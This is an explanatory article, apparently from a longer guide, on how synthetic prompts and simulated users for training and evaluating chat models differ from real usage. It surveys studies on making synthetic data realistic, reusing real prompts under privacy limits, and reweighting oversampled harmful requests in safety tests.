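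- Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, complying too readily or ignoring instructions. The two tests would then agree because both measure everyday quality, and neither ranking would say much about severe failures.

Comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious scenarios alone would help decide between these explanations. Release dates may also contribute to the agreement, because scores on both tests tended to improve over time. Two quite different tests could therefore produce similar rankings just by placing newer models above older ones. The judge could also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

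The agreement is compatible with large errors in the failure rates themselves. For two models *A* and *B*, the difference in overall failure rate is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\big(f_A(c) - f_B(c)\big)$$

If model *A* fails less often than model *B* on every type of request, it has a lower overall failure rate under any mix of those types. A synthetic test can then rank the models correctly even if its estimates of how often they fail are badly wrong.

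The mix of requests can change which model looks safer when each model does better on some kinds of request. Suppose the model in the opening example, with failure rates of 1%, 4% and 10%, is compared with one that fails on 3%, 4% and 5%. The first model is safer in real use, with an overall failure rate of 2.8% against 3.5%. On the synthetic test it looks worse, at 6.4% against 4.3%, so a developer who relied on that test would release the less safe model.

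### A reversal in a real search system

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes such a reversal, although in search quality rather than safety. Hussain and Nielbo studied the search assistant of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which answers questions from about 240,000 articles and declines to answer if it finds no relevant text. They compared five search methods on 1,000 queries from the site's logs and on three sets of 1,000 synthetic queries. GPT-5.2 wrote the first synthetic set from the articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded it into the other two, one of keywords and one of natural questions.

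The most expensive method, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then searches for text that resembles it. Hybrid search, the best of the cheap methods, combines keyword matching with a search by meaning. Hybrid search found something for 72.2% of real queries and HyDE for 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. On the synthetic keywords, the gain was 32.9 points, so they made HyDE's advantage look more than twice as large.

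Hussain and Nielbo put the contrast more strongly, writing that the synthetic queries implied a need for a language model in over 90% of cases, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. The same measure would give roughly 40% for synthetic keywords, because the methods that use a language model found something for 93% to 95% of synthetic queries and HyDE led hybrid search by 32.9 points. The two published percentages therefore seem to measure different things, and the gain in coverage is the safer comparison.

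The choice of queries changed which design scored higher. Hussain and Nielbo built a system that tries hybrid search first and calls a language model only if that finds nothing. On real queries, it scored 0.140 points higher than always using HyDE, on a scale from 1 to 5, and cut the average time from 96.2 to 65.6 seconds. On the synthetic keywords, always using HyDE scored 0.139 points higher.

The synthetic keywords were short too, so length alone doesn't explain this. Real users tended to type the name of a topic, such as "human anatomy", which matches an article directly. A typical synthetic query strung together descriptive words about impressionism, French painting and the 19th century. The results come from one encyclopedia, and its rule of declining to answer makes the score depend unusually heavily on finding any text at all.

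Synthetic queries made the cheap search method look worse here than it was for real users. But in tests of Kucia and Gawlik's university chatbot, generated questions made every search method look better, and cooperative simulated customers also tend to raise an agent's success rate. Developers therefore cannot correct a synthetic test by assuming it is always too easy or always too hard.

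## Making synthetic instructions resemble real use

Methods for making synthetic instructions more realistic vary in how much real data they need, from no chat logs to a large collection of real prompts. Editing the generator's prompt takes the least effort, but in AutoSim a classifier could easily recognise the resulting messages as synthetic. The methods below change more than the prompt. The first two need no chat logs, while the last two train models directly on large collections of them.

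### Rewriting messages in several styles

A developer without a chatbot log may still have messages that people wrote in another setting. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study from Amazon, started with 13,000 opening messages from customers to human agents. A model scored each message from 1 to 5 for grammar, politeness and range of vocabulary, then rewrote it twice, aiming for lower scores in one version and higher scores in the other while keeping the meaning. One terse rewrite turned a polite question about a trip to Paris into "paris next month. flights hotels?"

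The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to identify what each customer wanted, and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. The table compares each approach with training on the original messages alone.

| Approach | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on originals and both rewrites | +2.9% |
| Train on terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Train on formal rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Train on originals, rewrite users' messages during use | −1.9% |

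Training on terse messages alone did not help, even though people write more tersely to chatbots. The researchers conclude that variety in style matters more than matching one style. But the mixed set was three times as large as the others, which may explain some of its advantage. Rewriting users' messages during use seems to lose clues to what they want and adds a model call to every message.

The gain is small and comes from one narrow task. Rewriting leaves the mix of tasks unchanged, so it suits a developer whose data already covers the right requests but needs a different style.

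### Starting from a few hundred human queries

Airbnb had no real queries to learn from when it was preparing a search box that would accept ordinary language. In *CASTLE*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people what they would type in situations such as a solo work trip, and kept 500 answers as seeds.

To generate a query, their system draws one seed to guide the wording and two listings from a past search, one that the guest booked or showed interest in and one that attracted less interest. A language model then writes a query that fits the first listing better than the second. The two listings determine what the query is about and which listing is the correct answer when training a search model.

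The table shows the lengths of the resulting queries. Wei and colleagues used word counts to calculate the KL divergence. The last column is the total variation distance from real queries, calculated here from the three length groups.

| Queries | 1–2 words | 3–8 words | 9 or more | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 34.9% | 55.1% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Survey answers | 15.6% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
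| CASTLE with survey seeds | 3.9% | 85.3% | 10.8% | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| CASTLE with real queries as seeds | 8.1% | 86.7% | 5.2% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Survey seeds without listing pairs | 0.0% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 9.33 | 0.42 |
| Listing pairs without seeds | 0.0% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 12.91 | 0.88 |

Wei and colleagues describe the fall in KL from 9.33 to 1.01 as a 9.2-fold improvement, but KL penalises missing lengths very heavily. Total variation improved less, from 0.42 to 0.31. The survey answers are closer to real queries than anything the model generated from them, so realistic seeds do not guarantee realistic output. Where a real user typed "cabin", the generator tended to produce something like "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort", because it was given a detailed listing.

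Each query takes about 500 to 800 tokens of input and 100 to 150 of output to generate, and the system can produce 10,000 queries in under two hours. Every day, it compares the lengths of the new queries with those of the seeds and sets aside batches that differ too much. This catches sudden faults, but even a batch that matched the survey answers perfectly would have too few short queries. After launch, the researchers add up to 200 real queries a week to the seeds, sampling separately from each length group.

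### Tracing requests back to a user and a motive

SynthQuestions needs a much larger collection of prompts. Zhu and colleagues gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets and reduced them to 690,000 opening messages, keeping one from each cluster of similar requests. A model then scored the messages on seven criteria, including specificity and technical accuracy, and the researchers kept the 29,000 with full marks.

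For each of these requests, the researchers searched the web for the main concepts and took the top result. They had a model describe who might have read that page and why that person would make the request. They then used these examples to guide generation in the opposite direction, from web page to user to request. They used a 70B model for the 29,000 examples but only an 8B model to generate the much larger number of new users and motives.

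Llama 3 8B scored 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on a million SynthQuestions instructions. It scored 9.9% with a million from OpenHermes and 18.5% with ten million from MAmmoTH2. The datasets also differ in their responses, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the instructions.

The method is better at producing varied, difficult instructions than at matching real use. Only about 4% of the cleaned messages became examples, and one of the seven sources, UltraChat, contains no human queries. Nothing confirms that the invented motives resemble those of real users. Real users also send many unclear or ambiguous requests. The researchers noted that instructions that fail the basic criteria tend to be of this kind, and they discarded generated instructions that scored below 3 out of 7.

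### Matching how common each kind of user is

Even if every simulated user is believable, a dataset can contain too many curious, patient users and too few who send one curt order. In *Beyond Individual Personas*, Liu and colleagues try to correct this with a method called GroupPersona:

1. A model labels 1,000 reference dialogues on 12 aspects of the user's behaviour.
2. The system finds labels that follow from others. People who give commands to get a task done usually write briefly, for example, so brevity says little more about them.
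3. It groups the dialogues by their remaining labels, which produced 73 to 104 groups per reference set.
4. For each new dialogue, it draws a group in proportion to its size and gives the simulated user that group's habits, along with its typical message length and number of turns.

GroupPersona had the lowest average JS divergence of the eight methods compared, 0.177 against 0.234 for the next best. Measured from the floor of 0.026, its divergence was about 27% lower than the next best method's. Assigning dialogues to groups at random raised the divergence to 0.245, so the choice of groups matters. Leaving out message lengths and turn counts raised it to 0.243.

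The other methods saw only the openings of the test dialogues, so GroupPersona's advantage may come largely from having population data at all. Liu and colleagues left the effect on trained assistants to future work.

A developer without reference dialogues can mix two simulators whose behaviors complement each other. Mehri and colleagues found that the mix resembles real users more closely than either simulator alone.

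### Training the generator on real users

A developer with a large conversation log can train a user model such as UserLM. At Google, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained a newer set of user models on WildChat for *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). They removed toxic and non-English conversations, which left 284,168, and then removed conversations with repeated ten-word sequences in their opening messages, which left 135,901.

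Before writing each message, the user model privately assesses the assistant's last response and rates it from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments used in training, so they are a model's guesses about what users thought. The resulting messages were scored by comparing ten text statistics with those of real users, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.51 when told to act as a user, 0.77 after training on user messages, and 0.86 when the assessments were added to the training.

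This realism improved the assistant only slightly. Before training, a small assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench. With the same judge supplying the rewards, it reached 39.8% after practising with a prompted simulator and 41.1% with the best trained one. Suh and colleagues had found an eight-point difference between their simplest simulator and their trained one. The difference was probably smaller in the Google study partly because every conversation opened with a real user's message, which closed over a third of the gap in Suh and colleagues' study. The Google study also used smaller models.

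Using the private ratings as the reward, instead of a separate judge model, cut the computing needed for reinforcement learning by more than half and gave a similar score of 41.4%.

Training on synthetic user messages would remove the need for a log of real ones. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua explain why the team behind the HumanLM user models gave up on this after about a month. The team trained one model to imitate 10,000 synthetic responses to Reddit posts and another to imitate about 10,000 real ones, rewarding similarity to the target response. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data.

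The synthetic responses mostly agreed or disagreed with a post for similar reasons, while real people also mocked the poster or questioned the premise. Another model, Qwen3-8B, could predict GPT-4o mini's responses nearly as well as its own, but it was much less able to predict real people's responses. The synthetic reward alone would have misled a developer into thinking the training was working.

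The comparison shows that synthetic responses are easier to imitate than real ones. The reward on real data barely rose, so there is little sign that the model learned much from it. Wu and Khatua report no test of the synthetic-trained model on real responses. They suggest that a small amount of real data could still help seed more targeted synthetic data.

### Keeping real prompts and replacing the answers

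If users have consented, a developer can train on their prompts directly and replace only the outdated responses. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) took opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had newer models answer the remaining 453,889 messages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting data and used MT-Bench to compare this with training on Magpie's model-written prompts.

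| Prompts | Responses | Number of prompts | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS users | Best of the original responses | Not stated | 4.15 |
| LMSYS users | Llama 3.1 405B | 453,055 | 6.82 |
| Magpie | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 |
| LMSYS users | Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 6.20 |
| Magpie | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 |
| LMSYS users | Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 6.50 |

New responses raised the score by about 2.7 points. With the same number of prompts and the same model answering, real prompts led to scores 0.6 to 0.7 points higher than Magpie's did. That is a clearer advantage than Sun and colleagues found, but some of it may come from Ma and colleagues choosing the best-scoring examples from a larger pool.

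OLMo 2 13B was the one exception among the four models they trained. It scored 6.49 with the real prompts and 6.85 with a Magpie set that included longer conversations. Training on the real prompts gave a higher score on the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) but a much lower one on the second (5.39 against 6.50), so realistic opening messages are not enough to teach a model how to continue a conversation.

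Replacing the original responses becomes more important as logs age. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a reward model preferred a stronger model's new responses to WildChat's original ones in 88% to 90% of comparisons. But in longer conversations, the user's next message may refer to something that the new response doesn't say. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) kept WildChat's user messages and had Llama 3.1 8B reconstruct the responses from the surrounding conversation. The researchers still had to simulate users for maths, because they knew of no open log of people working through complex reasoning problems.

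### What developers give up

Using real prompts raises questions of privacy and consent. WildChat's users agreed to the release of their conversations, but a company's customers may have agreed only to internal use, or to no training at all. Differential privacy offers a compromise by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. For two logs *X* and *X′* that differ in one record, a training procedure *T* must satisfy

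$$\Pr[T(X)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T(X')\in S] + \delta$$

for every set of possible results *S*. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trains a generator on Chatbot Arena prompts with differential privacy and uses its output in place of the originals. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) learns a model of users' preferences privately and then applies it to public prompts. This protects the private prompts but does not reproduce their mix of requests. Differential privacy also makes rare requests harder to learn, because it limits how much the result can depend on any one request.

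Filtering a log of real conversations can remove the messy requests that make it valuable. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) removed WildChat conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) dropped very short prompts because they tend to produce simple behaviour that offers little to explain. These choices suited the studies, but a training set filtered this way would be missing many of the same requests as synthetic sets.

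A developer can often keep an awkward prompt and control the response instead. The model can learn to ask a question when a message is vague and to refuse when it is toxic. Capping repeated prompts is better than deleting them. *Would this change your answer?* keeps up to five prompts that share the same first 100 characters, which stops automated templates from dominating the data but leaves some examples of each.

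Old questions stay dated even when a developer generates new responses to them. The first WildChat release ends in spring 2024, so it contains nothing about later events or products. Training on one log also makes a model reproduce the habits of that log's users, as Suh and Chang found with trained user models. Combining several logs reduces this effect, and a classifier can help choose the conversations most similar to a developer's own traffic.

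There is some evidence that the benefits of a trained user model extend beyond the conversations it was trained on. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with a second user model, trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The assistant trained with the first user model scored 82.8 out of 100, and the next best scored 76.8. Both user models were trained on WildChat, though, so this does not show that the benefit would carry over to another site's users.

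### When to depart from real use

A set of prompts that exactly matched real use would contain very few rare but serious requests. Suppose that a type of harmful request makes up 0.1% of traffic and a developer can test 10,000 prompts. Sampling in proportion to traffic would give only 10 examples of that type. If the model mishandled 5% of such requests, there would be a 60% chance that it handled all 10 correctly and the developer missed the problem. With 500 examples, the developer could expect about 25 failures.

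Raising the number to 500 means that these requests make up 5% of the set instead of 0.1%. To estimate how often something happens in real use, the developer can reweight the results as for a safety test, giving each of these prompts a weight of

$$\frac{0.001}{0.05} = 0.02$$

Suppose harmful requests originally made up 0.1% of prompts but make up 500 of the 10,000 prompts in a test set. Giving each harmful request a weight of 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, makes the 500 count as 10, which restores the original frequency. Each of the other 9,500 prompts gets a weight of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. If the model failed on 25 of the harmful requests and 95 of the others, the unweighted failure rate would be 1.20% and the weighted rate would be 1.00%.

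The weights can restore a frequency only if the developer already knows it. The developer has to estimate the 0.1% from a random sample of real messages, and 10 cases in a sample of 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Applying these weights in training would cancel the effect of adding the extra examples. The 500 prompts should also describe different situations, because 50 rewordings of each of 10 requests would cover only 10 situations.

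A developer may also oversample for reasons other than harm, such as needing examples for a tool that nobody has used yet. Wei and colleagues recommend generating more queries about unusual properties and rare combinations of features, because real traffic concentrates on popular destinations and common amenities.

For these reasons, a developer needs one dataset for teaching the model and another for estimating rates. The teaching set can reflect the developer's priorities. The estimation set should be a random sample of real messages, or a sample with known weights, and the developer should not use it to choose seeds, adjust prompts or train the model. No user's messages should appear in both sets. When Naous and colleagues split WildChat to train UserLM, they kept all of each user's conversations in the same subset.

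### Checks before accepting a synthetic set

A developer should set the limits for these checks before generating the data, and leave out or reweight any deliberate additions.

A synthetic set's distance from real use is easiest to interpret when divided by the distance between two real samples, which serves as a floor. GroupPersona's JS of 0.177 is about seven times its floor. When Mehri and colleagues tested simulators, the best score on coding was 0.246, about nine times the floor. Requiring a ratio of 1 would therefore reject every method measured so far. A more practical limit is the distance between the developer's log and data from a second real population. If the synthetic set exceeds that limit, forward and backward KL can help show why.

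A classifier can find differences that this distance misses, but it must not be one the developer used to select or improve the instructions. Otherwise, the set may pass because of that classifier's weaknesses. The developer should train a new classifier on one batch of real and synthetic messages and test it on another, with different users and newly generated instructions. It should be no more accurate than the same kind of classifier is at separating two real logs.

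Developers need to compare each request type's share of the real log with its share of the synthetic set separately, because a small average distance between the two can hide a missing type. They can limit the ratio of real share to synthetic share for every type, since failures on a type will count that many times more in real use than in the synthetic set. Any type that appears in the log but not in the synthetic set has to be added, however good the other results are.

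The most important check is how well a model performs on real prompts it has not seen. Airbnb's synthetic queries raised the accuracy of one ranking model from 62.0% to 88.4%, but Wei and colleagues measured this on other synthetic queries from the same generator, so the gain for real guests is unknown. A better test is to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in its prompts, with the same number of examples and the same model writing the responses. Both copies then answer recent messages from users whose data was not used in training, preferably including some from another site. The developer should compare results separately for short, incomplete and sensitive requests, since a good average can hide failures on any of them.
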